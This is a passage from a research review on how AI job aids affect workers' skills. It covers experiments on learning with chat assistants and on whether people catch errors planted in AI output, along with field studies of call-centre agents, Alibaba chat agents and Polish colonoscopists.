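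In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone a short test before the assistant appeared and used it to decide whom to drop. They lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions these participants had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the assistant. With these changes, the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which chance would still not easily explain. The gap in skipping was not statistically significant, so the second experiment alone doesn't show that AI users gave up more often. The reading experiment did find a significant difference in skipping, but answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips in that experiment.

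The lower scores are not deskilling in the ordinary sense, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. One likely cause is missed practice, since the control group had worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The other likely cause is effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people have watched an assistant finish a problem in seconds, doing the next one by hand feels slower and harder than it would have before. If effort explains most of the difference, the effect may not carry over to frontline work. An online participant loses nothing by pressing "skip", whereas a technician who gives up still has a customer waiting for the machine.

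Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%, and skipped 5%. The drop in performance seems to come from getting answers, not from getting hints.

The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and the chat records mostly support this. They solved 89% of the final problems, which the assistant can't have caused because they didn't use it. They were presumably better at fractions or more determined, and the initial test of three easy problems was too crude to detect the difference. People who ask for hints may likewise differ from people who ask for answers before they use the assistant, so comparisons between the two groups call for caution.

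Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bastani and colleagues assigned high-school students different types of AI help while they practised maths. Some used ordinary GPT-4, and others used a tutor with safeguards, built to support students' own work instead of just supplying answers. Students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse alone afterwards than students who had never had AI. The tutor with safeguards avoided much of that harm. Because the students didn't choose their version, this is stronger evidence that the type of help matters than the comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

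Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked more closely at what people say to an assistant. Participants played the end of a game of Connect Four or Othello with an assistant that would give the best next move if asked, then played similar positions alone. People who typed out their own reasoning tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match), and people who asked for a solution tended to play worse (−0.22). These are only correlations, and keen players may be more inclined to think aloud, but the findings fit the results from the maths tutors.

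The chat-assistant experiment closest to paid work is by Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Scientific American reports that 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

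The engineers in this experiment's comparison group had ordinary job aids, and they learned more than colleagues who also had an AI job aid. Most employers face the same choice, since a technician who loses her AI assistant goes back to a manual. A quiz is a limited measure, though, because someone who can't explain an error on paper might still find it with the program in front of her.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of AI help. Participants had to put six objects in order by following five logical rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI available, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed where one object belonged and cost the participant a little of the bonus. One group paid nearly twice as much per request as another.

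Every group got faster with practice, but the group with cheap help improved least. Between the first and last phases, participants without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test, so it could well be chance. In the final phase, all the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. If frontline workers showed the same pattern during an AI outage, they would work more slowly but would not make more mistakes.

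How often people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved, once Wu and colleagues had accounted for initial ability and independent effort. The share of time they spent working on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement. This fits the idea that workers should make their own attempt first, but participants chose how long to hold out, so the result may again reflect how determined they were. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the AI phase to predict unaided performance, the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't.

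Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email with a report attached, in which an imaginary boss asked what had gone wrong in a business such as a café and how to fix it. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, without the assistant, everyone had to explain the root cause to the boss and answer two multiple-choice questions about the case. Their pay depended on how well they did.

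The less-educated participants gained most. With the assistant, the average member of this group wrote an answer that would have ranked at roughly the 89th percentile among similar people without it. On the follow-up questions, the average member ranked at about the 57th percentile, so the group kept a small part of its gain. More-educated participants also scored slightly higher after using AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

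The follow-up questions favoured the AI group, however, because the main one asked participants to state the root cause, which the assistant had already helped that group find. Similarly, the technician who has just repaired an excavator with her assistant's help will probably know what was wrong with it, but she may still be unable to diagnose the next one. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the effect "carry over" instead of learning.

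They also split the AI group by how much help people requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who requested a lot of help, the quick and the slow handed in equally good answers, so an employer who saw only those answers could not have told the two groups apart. But the slow ones did far better on the follow-up questions, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The quick ones did barely better than people who had hurried and requested little help. Nobody assigned people to be quick or slow, so part of the difference may be that careful people remember more.

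### Why the results disagree

The clearest pattern is that results depend on whether the person or the aid does the part of the work that has to be learned. A beginner with the welding headset still moves the torch, and the display only shows how he is doing. A participant who types "answer?" next to a fraction problem has done none of the arithmetic. This explanation has better support than the others because Bastani and colleagues assigned the type of help at random, while the others rely on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways at once.

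With most AI job aids for technicians, the assistant supplies the diagnosis and the technician does the repair. If the pattern holds, she should get better at repairs but not much better at diagnosis. An employer who watched her change a pump during an outage could be falsely reassured, because the hard part was working out that the pump needed changing.

The aids also came out best where the comparison group couldn't tell whether it was doing well. The beginners who learned to weld from videos had nothing to correct them during a weld, and the people who taught robots without guidance didn't know what they were doing wrong. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, so they were learning from mistakes that the AI users avoided making.

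So the answer for an employer depends on what training new staff would get without the aid. If they would otherwise work beside a senior mechanic, Büttner and colleagues' result suggests that they will learn less from the aid. New staff who would otherwise watch a video and then be left to work alone may well learn more from the aid. In most of these experiments, the alternative is somewhere in between, with prompt and accurate correction that people in a busy workshop or shop often don't get.

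Cruces and colleagues asked about the case that participants had just worked on, while most of the other experiments set new problems of the same kind. Workers face both kinds of problem on the job. A call-centre agent who has used an aid to solve the same billing problem 50 times may need only to recall the answer when the aid is down. A mechanic who faces a fault she hasn't seen before needs to reason it out, and the experiments with new problems are a better guide to how she will do.

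The effect of delay is the least certain. Apart from the experiments by Büttner and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, most of these tests came within minutes of the last use of the aid. Testing so soon could exaggerate the harm, because people who have just lost an assistant may be annoyed or out of rhythm and could be back to normal by the next morning. It could also hide harm, as it did on the first day of the assembly experiment, when participants who would later perform very differently had all just built the model from memory. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. This is evidence that the effect is not only a passing annoyance, but it comes from a single study of students.

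### How far this applies to frontline workers

Most of these sessions ended within an hour or two, but a worker may use a job aid every day for years. Over that time, a small effect could build up, or it could fade as people learn when they need the aid. Long experiments are scarce even for augmented reality, which researchers have studied for much longer than chat assistants. Chinichian and Palm cite meta-analyses in which augmented and virtual reality training improved skill and learning by about 0.6 standard deviations, a sizeable gain. They add that most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, few of which report whether the skill lasted.

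The participants and tasks also differ from those in frontline work. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and most stood to lose no more than a small bonus for a wrong answer. Some may also have cheated. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of their comparison group used AI anyway, and Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use it. Such cheating would make the groups look more alike than they should. The hands-on experiments are closer to frontline work, but their aids displayed fixed instructions or measured a movement. None of these experiments gave technicians, nurses or shop staff a chat assistant and then took it away.

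The assistants were also unusually reliable. Both Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave their assistants the right answers in advance, and the one in the puzzle experiment was always correct. Participants therefore had little reason to check anything. These experiments can't show whether a worker whose aid is sometimes wrong would stay more alert and so learn more, or would learn the errors too.

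Most importantly, nearly all of this evidence is about learning. The welders, coders and puzzle-solvers were acquiring a skill, so a poor result in their tests points to never-skilling. The participants in the fraction experiments started with a skill, but they used the assistant for only a few minutes. These results therefore can't supply the yearly rate of erosion that the model by Singh and colleagues needs. An experiment on deskilling would give a random half of a skilled workforce an AI job aid for several months.

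The experiments give fairly good grounds to expect that an aid that supplies answers will slow a new hire's learning, but almost no grounds to predict whether it will erode the skills of a mechanic with twenty years' experience. Evidence on established skill comes mainly from workplaces where the aid was not randomly assigned, such as colonoscopy clinics, call centres during outages, and the accounting firm whose staff had forgotten routine tasks after more than a decade of using automated software.

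## Experiments on catching wrong instructions

Several of the chat assistants in those experiments were always right, so their users had no mistakes to catch. To study detection, researchers insert a few errors into the aid's output, make sure participants can see evidence that contradicts each one, and count how many people act on the errors anyway. Employers rarely have this figure because errors that nobody catches in ordinary work usually leave no record.

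### Flight simulators

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults arose in every ten-minute block. The system corrected most of them, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. In one group, each person's system always corrected the same number of faults per block, either 14 or 9. In the other group, the system alternated between the two from block to block.

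After the fourth block, people whose system kept changing were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose system was steady caught far fewer. The researchers attributed this to complacency, meaning that people check automation too little when it seems to be working. People with a steady system did no better when it missed 7 faults in 16 than when it missed 2, although the subgroups were so small that a real difference could have gone undetected.

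For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut off the automatic system to imitate a complete breakdown. People who had worked with the steady system then caught more faults than before, but never as many as the other group. A clinician whose note checker stops working in the background might be just as slow to take over.

In a journal article the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the steady system's disadvantage became substantial after about 20 minutes. They also found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whichever system they had. So people could see the faults, and probably missed them because they were busy, though some of the neglect was because the researchers had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. A call-centre agent who reads a suggested answer while the customer is still talking is in much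 the same position.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then asked whether people with an aid miss things that they would notice without one. In their 1999 experiment, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, with 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had only gauges and a map. The others also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to press. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the researchers warned this group that the aid was imperfect and told them that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no alert, and on six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map.

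Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no alert, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. The result is still strong because both groups had the same gauges and events. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

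On average, the students thought that about 82% of the aid's recommendations were right, when 94% were. Since they underestimated its accuracy, blind faith in the aid doesn't explain well why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who said that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. An employer might be right to buy this aid based on the total alone, but the lost responses were on events that people without the aid almost never got wrong. If each of those errors did about twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid's advantage would disappear.

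In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the gauges. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation also made no detectable difference.

### Customer-service answers written by AI

A worker can see whether a gauge reading matches the aid's instruction. Written advice is harder to check, partly because language models can produce fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

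*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people on errors in text attributed to AI. Participants imagined that they worked for a business, read some facts, and then reviewed text that an AI had supposedly written from those facts. In the first experiment, they accepted or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. The third said the shop was open 24/7, though it closed every evening, and the fourth promised free shipping on all orders, though only those over $50 qualified.

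Le and Kunz varied how accountable participants were for checking. One version of the instructions told participants to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager for review. The other version said they were responsible only for basic verification and that no manager would review the posts. Participants then rated how accountable they felt.

Complacency in these experiments means a tendency to neglect checking AI output intentionally, even when it contains errors. Le and Kunz scored each person's complacency separately from the decision to accept or reject. The first three experiments linked felt accountability to complacency, and complacency to the decision. In the table, odds of 1 to 1 mean half the people accept the error.

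| Planted error | Rise in complacency for each point of accountability lost | Odds of accepting the error for each point of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Shop open 24/7 | 0.30 | 1.75 times as high |
| Free shipping on all orders | 0.30 | 1.6 times as high |
| Customers praised the colours (no review mentioned them) | 0.20 | 1.7 times as high |
| Online-only car offer also valid in the showroom | 0.29 | 1.4 times as high |

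The third row comes from 160 people who worked in retail, more than a quarter of them for over ten years. Complacency made no significant difference to acceptance of the two accurate posts in the first experiment, as one would expect if the score measures failure to check and not a general liking for AI.

The combined effect is modest. In the retail experiment, the weaker instructions lowered felt accountability by 1.16 points. If half of the workers would otherwise have accepted the false summary, the estimated effect through complacency would raise that share to about 53%. The same calculation gives about 57% for the car-dealership experiment, where the instructions changed people's feelings much more.

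Even these figures may overstate the effect. The analysis used how accountable each person felt, not which instructions they were randomly assigned, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever they are told. The article doesn't give acceptance rates for the two sets of instructions, which would have shown whether the instructions made a difference. Apart from the path through complacency, accountability had no significant effect on acceptance, and for the free-shipping post the estimate was in the opposite direction. The experiments therefore show that people who feel less accountable are more complacent and that complacent people accept more errors, but not that stricter instructions reduce the number of errors that get through.

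An older experiment with airline technology had similarly mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied accountability among pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

"Complacency" may also be an unfair word. Le and Kunz had told the low-accountability group that basic checking was enough, so those who checked lightly were partly following instructions. The same happens at work when a manager tells staff that the assistant's answers are fine and the queue is long.

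The fourth experiment in the series varied task load and complexity. Participants processed a refund request in which the AI had left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Some read that they had several other urgent tasks, and some read a more detailed version of the refund procedure. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when people found the task complex and had the heavy load (complacency was 0.37 higher for each point of accountability lost). In the other three combinations, the link was between 0.00 and 0.14 and could have been due to chance.

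This agrees with the simulator results on busy people, but the evidence is weaker. Participants only read that they were busy, whereas the people in the simulator had two other tasks to do. Participants also accepted or rejected the AI's report, but Le and Kunz instead analysed how willing people said they were to oversee AI output.

The last two experiments also rely on ratings. In one, about scheduling at a clinic, complacent people were less willing to check, but only when their work was closely tied to that of a team. In the other, about a warranty claim, more complacent people tended to trust wrong output more when they expected their employer to judge them on following procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on results. Teamwork and the way employers judge workers could plausibly matter in these ways, but nobody knows yet whether they would change how many wrong letters reach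 a customer.

### Looking and recognising

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three questions about someone who reads a wrong answer: whether they suspect it needs checking, whether they check it against another source, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their June 2026 review measure the decision, but few directly measure suspicion or checking. These studies often can't show whether a participant who followed a hallucinated instruction never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and still missed the error.

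Employers mainly need to distinguish between workers not checking an instruction and workers checking it but not recognising the error. The share of errors a worker catches is roughly the share she checks multiplied by the share of those she recognises. If an experienced technician checks 40% of the relief-valve settings her assistant gives her and recognises 95% of the wrong ones she checks, she catches 38% of the errors. A trainee who checks 90% but recognises only half of the wrong ones she checks catches 45%. As this invented example illustrates, a much less skilled worker can catch more errors by checking more often.

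Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which professional pilots failed to check a warning system's false report of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule and could have applied it, so more training in diagnosing fires would probably not have helped.

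Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Technicians who are asked whether they checked the plate on a machine may therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes.

Other people hesitate over an aid's answer but follow it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (not the Liu of the fraction experiments) inserted plausible false statements into a language model's answers while 77 people did quizzes, summaries and trip planning. The people who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly, and accepted false statements despite hesitating over them.

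Recognising an error depends more on knowledge than looking for one does. Radiologists have to look at a mammogram to read it, so failure to look explains fewer of their mistakes. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with recommendations that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

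In other studies, experience made no difference or was even associated with more errors. Among the retail workers in Le and Kunz's second experiment, years in the trade were not significantly related to accepting the false summary. That isn't surprising, because anyone who reread the customer reviews could see that none of them mentioned colours. Mosier's research found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors, possibly because they had learned not to check after years of reliable automation.

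Task knowledge seems to help workers more with judging evidence in front of them than with deciding to look for it. An aid that weakens a technician's skill should therefore make her worse at recognising errors, but it may leave her habit of checking intact.

Knowledge can also prompt people to check an answer, if it seems odd. The technician would surely have questioned a setting of 2,400 bar, but 240 is an ordinary figure for an excavator, so it wouldn't have seemed strange to her. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who said they had come across a hallucination, 58% described poor content as the main sign. The survey couldn't count hallucinations that read well enough to go unnoticed.

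Knowing which kinds of answer go wrong is more useful for catching errors like the valve setting. A technician who knows that pressures differ between versions can check every pressure, even if it looks reasonable. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising. In one study they review, people who had read a description of where an AI tended to fail were better at detecting its errors. But no study has compared how closely people check different kinds of content from the same assistant, such as pressures and part names.

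Familiarity with AI does not seem to substitute for knowledge of the task. In the retail experiment, the odds of accepting the false summary roughly doubled with each extra point of self-rated readiness to use AI. In the car-dealership experiment, people with more experience of AI were also more likely to accept the error. Neither result proves that using AI makes people careless, but employers should not assume that the workers keenest to use AI are the best at catching its mistakes.

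Language models now advise clinicians too, but there is little evidence on how well clinicians detect wrong advice from them. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate tested practising clinicians. The closest is a 2026 randomised trial in which Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning did not change how much the students followed its advice. The trial did not compare the effects of wrong and right advice, so it doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses a qualified clinician would catch.

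### When fewer errors let more through

The number of wrong instructions that workers act on depends on how many the aid produces and how many the workers catch. If an aid gives *N* instructions, a share *e* of them is wrong, and workers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, the number that gets through is:

N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose a company replaces its assistant with one that makes half as many errors, and its technicians check less as a result.

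| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong instructions | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Share of wrong instructions caught | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong instructions acted on | 40 | 50 |

The new assistant is twice as good by the vendor's measure, but ten more wrong instructions reach a machine than with the old one. Technicians would have to catch more than 60% of the new assistant's errors to bring the number below the old assistant's. The company can't tell from the vendor's accuracy figure alone whether they will.

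These percentages are illustrative, and detection may not fall this much when an aid improves. Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between the better and worse of their steady systems. But the recruiters in Crowston and Bolici's account were more careful when their AI was less accurate. People who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, also tend to miss a larger share of them as the targets become rarer.

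Detection may also fall because keeping people checking costs more as errors get rarer, as in Bastani and Cachon's example. If comparing a setting with the plate takes two minutes, a technician who checks every setting spends about 100 minutes per error found with the old assistant and 200 with the new one.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust an aid too little, which Ibrahim and colleagues treat as the opposite failure to overreliance. They cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. One cause is seeing the system make a mistake, so occasional errors might make workers stop using an aid instead of keeping them alert.

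Rejecting good advice makes performance worse. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of the events on which it was right, compared with 82% for students who had only the gauges. A student who ignored the aid completely would have avoided every commission error but probably done worse overall.

The share of errors caught is not enough to judge a worker or a remedy, because someone who rejects everything catches 100% of the errors. In an experiment with 400 people, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people to rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision.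 In Le and Kunz's first experiment, people with more experience of AI were more likely to reject one of the two accurate posts, but no better at rejecting the false ones.

False rejections also become more of a problem as an aid improves. Suppose the technicians in the earlier table also reject 5% of correct instructions. With the old assistant, they reject 490 correct instructions and 160 wrong ones, so about one objection in four is justified. With the new assistant, they reject 495 correct instructions and 50 wrong ones, so only about one in eleven is justified. A supervisor who keeps hearing mistaken objections may tell the technicians to trust the assistant, and so lose the justified objections too.

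### What planted errors exaggerate or miss

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in any aid that a company would keep. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. Half of the posts in Le and Kunz's first experiment were false, and in the other five every participant saw a single piece of AI text, which was always wrong. If only one instruction in a hundred were wrong, each participant would meet so few errors that researchers would need a very large number of participants to measure detection. But frequent errors may keep people more alert than they would be at work, so the experiments could overstate how well workers detect errors.

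The lack of consequences probably has the opposite effect. Skitka's students were earning course credit, and nobody in Le and Kunz's experiments had to face a customer who arrived at a closed shop, so participants had less reason to check than workers do. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so an employer can't take the 65% or the 41% as an estimate for its own staff. The comparisons between people with and without the aid, or with a steady and a changing system, are more trustworthy than the percentages, because the groups being compared were equally free of consequences.

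Checking was also unusually easy in these experiments. The gauges were always right and on the same screen as the aid, and Le and Kunz's participants had the correct facts from the start. The technician has to walk to the machine, find the plate, and then find a matching manual, which may also be wrong. Experiments with a perfect source close at hand mostly measure whether people bother to look, and are less informative about errors that a careful worker could miss even after checking.

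Rejecting an answer took participants almost no effort. In Le and Kunz's scenarios, the task ended when a person rejected the AI's letter. At work, she would still have to write the letter herself, perhaps with the customer on the line. If she doesn't know how, she has a strong reason to persuade herself that the AI's version is good enough. Losing a skill could therefore make people worse at catching errors in another way, which experiments that end at "reject" can't detect.

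Finally, these experiments were as short as most of the learning experiments, so they can't show how people's checking changes with long use. Over a year, a technician might discover that her assistant confuses versions of the same excavator and start checking for that mistake. Or she might stop checking because the assistant was right every time she looked.

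## Studies of workers using AI aids on the job

Studies in real workplaces can follow workers for months as they deal with actual customers and patients. Fair comparisons are hard to find, though, because employers seldom assign an aid at random and almost never take it away to see how people manage. Researchers therefore look for times when workers happened to be without it.

### Call-centre agents when the assistant crashed

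Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found such times in records of software crashes. This is the customer-support study that Crowston and Bolici summarised, and its revised version covers 5,172 agents. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered chats from small American businesses about a large company's software. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. Starting mainly in autumn 2020, 1,636 of the agents received an assistant built on a GPT model, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore a suggestion.

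Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared customer support agents' work before and after they got an AI assistant with that of agents still waiting for it. They could do this because only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team got access in different months. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth, but the most skilled fifth resolved no more problems per hour, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

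All of these figures describe people who could use the aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at large outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to find out whether the agents had learned anything. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer running a load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

During outages, agents who had used the assistant for one month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those with three months of access were faster. The gains appeared among agents who had followed its advice closely in their first month. Agents who had mostly ignored the advice were no faster during outages, however long they had had access.

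This is the best field evidence that an AI job aid can teach people something they retain, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the outage analysis measures only how long chats lasted, because the company had no record of whether each chat solved the problem. A chat may have been short because the agent knew the answer or because she gave up.

The estimates are also noisy and suspiciously large. Agents finished chats 10–15% faster with the assistant running than before they had it, saving roughly four to six minutes. During outages, the estimated saving was 15–25%. Losing the assistant is very unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages were rare and not random. If the later ones happened to fall on easier days, some of the apparent learning between the first month and the third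 would be due to chance timing.

Some agents may still have had the assistant. A crash could cut off agents who logged in after it but not those already logged in, and the analysis covers whole periods in which many chats were affected. Including agents who still had suggestions would make the group look more capable of working without the assistant than it was.

The comparison also starts from how agents worked before they had the assistant, so it provides little evidence about people hired afterwards, who have no such record. Those are the agents at risk of never-skilling, and a call centre soon has many of them because turnover is high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year.

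### Why following the advice helped here

In the laboratory studies of chat assistants, people who asked for answers did worst when they later worked without the assistant. In the call centre, the workers who followed the AI's advice most closely seem to have learned the most. One reason may be that they could reuse the advice, such as a good question to ask a customer, whereas the solution to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next.

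For instance, some customers complain that they can't track employees' hours on business trips. Customers with the premium version of the software should have that feature, so the agent has a fault to diagnose. Customers with the standard version need to upgrade. An agent who has seen the assistant make this distinction a few times can make it herself. (The rental-yard technician needed much the same habit with her two versions of an excavator.)

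Agents who used a suggestion also saw how the customer responded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this explains why agents who didn't use the suggestions didn't improve. Someone who never tries a more sympathetic phrase, or never pauses to sum up the problem, doesn't find out that customers like it. Managers' advice was also weak. They gave each agent a short weekly session, and some just told agents to reduce their handling time.

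The agents also kept doing much of the work themselves. Even the third of agents who followed the advice most closely used only a little more than half of the suggestions, and the assistant offered none in 30–40% of chats. All the agents therefore got regular, unplanned practice working without help. A current assistant that can answer nearly everything would remove much of that practice, so the result from 2020 and 2021 may not apply to it.

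Following the advice may also have made less difference than it seems, because agents chose whether to follow it. Newer agents, who have more left to learn, followed more of it at first (37% of suggestions for those with under three months' experience, compared with 30% for those with over a year). Keener learners may have been more willing to try the suggestions.

The best agents followed more of the AI's advice over time, and their use of it rose as quickly as other agents' did, even though following it slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may be relying on the AI too much because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. The outage results are not broken down by skill, so they don't show whether the best agents could still write better replies when the AI was unavailable.

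### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Unlike the outage analysis, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a fair comparison, because Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly chose which of its after-sales chat agents would get an AI assistant. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The chats were about refunds, returns, repairs and shipping fees, and agents often handled several at once.

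Agents with the assistant identified problems and finished chats sooner, and they received better ratings. But their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other agents' customers did. This is a reason for caution about the outage analysis, which used only chat length, since shorter chats did not mean that more problems stayed solved.

As in the earlier study, the weakest agents gained most. Agents whose customer ratings were in the top fifth before the trial saw their ratings fall, and more of their customers returned within three days. Ni and colleagues compared them with equally good agents who had no assistant, so the decline isn't just regression to the mean.

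The assistant seems to have disrupted top agents' already effective way of handling several chats at once, which is a more likely explanation than deskilling. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat in question and answered more slowly, and more customers contacted the company again within ten minutes. If disruption was the cause, these agents might recover as soon as the assistant was switched off, unlike agents who had lost the skill.

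The assistant worked mainly in the opening stage of a chat, when the agent identifies the issue and proposes a solution, yet agents who used it also replied faster in the closing stage. This could be a sign of learning, but it may also be an effect of the assistant's earlier help, because a chat that begins with a clear diagnosis is easier to finish. The trial compares agents who have the assistant with agents who don't, so it doesn't show what the first group could do alone. To measure that, Alibaba would have to withdraw the assistant from some of them, again at random.

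### Colonoscopy in Poland

Studies of customer-service work mostly show how people learn a job. Field studies have come closest to measuring an established skill in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI aid analyses the camera's video and marks anything that resembles a polyp. Doctors judge one another by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer afterwards, so the rate gives some indication of the quality of a doctor's work.

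Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the aid turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. In the three months before the aid was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

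The rate was 25.3% on days when the aid was on. A hospital that started measuring only after the aid was introduced would have compared this with 22.4% on days without it and concluded that the aid was helping. Only the rate from before the introduction suggests that patients were worse off on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomised trials could have the same flaw if the doctors in them were already using AI for their other patients.

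But that 25.3% can also be evidence against deskilling, because anything that made adenomas harder to find in early 2022, or rarer among the patients, would have lowered both figures. An obvious candidate is Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors with less time or more fatigue.

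The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They couldn't adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no record of it. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand. That could mean doctors there had more skill to lose, or only that their rates had been unusually high for those three months and then returned to normal.

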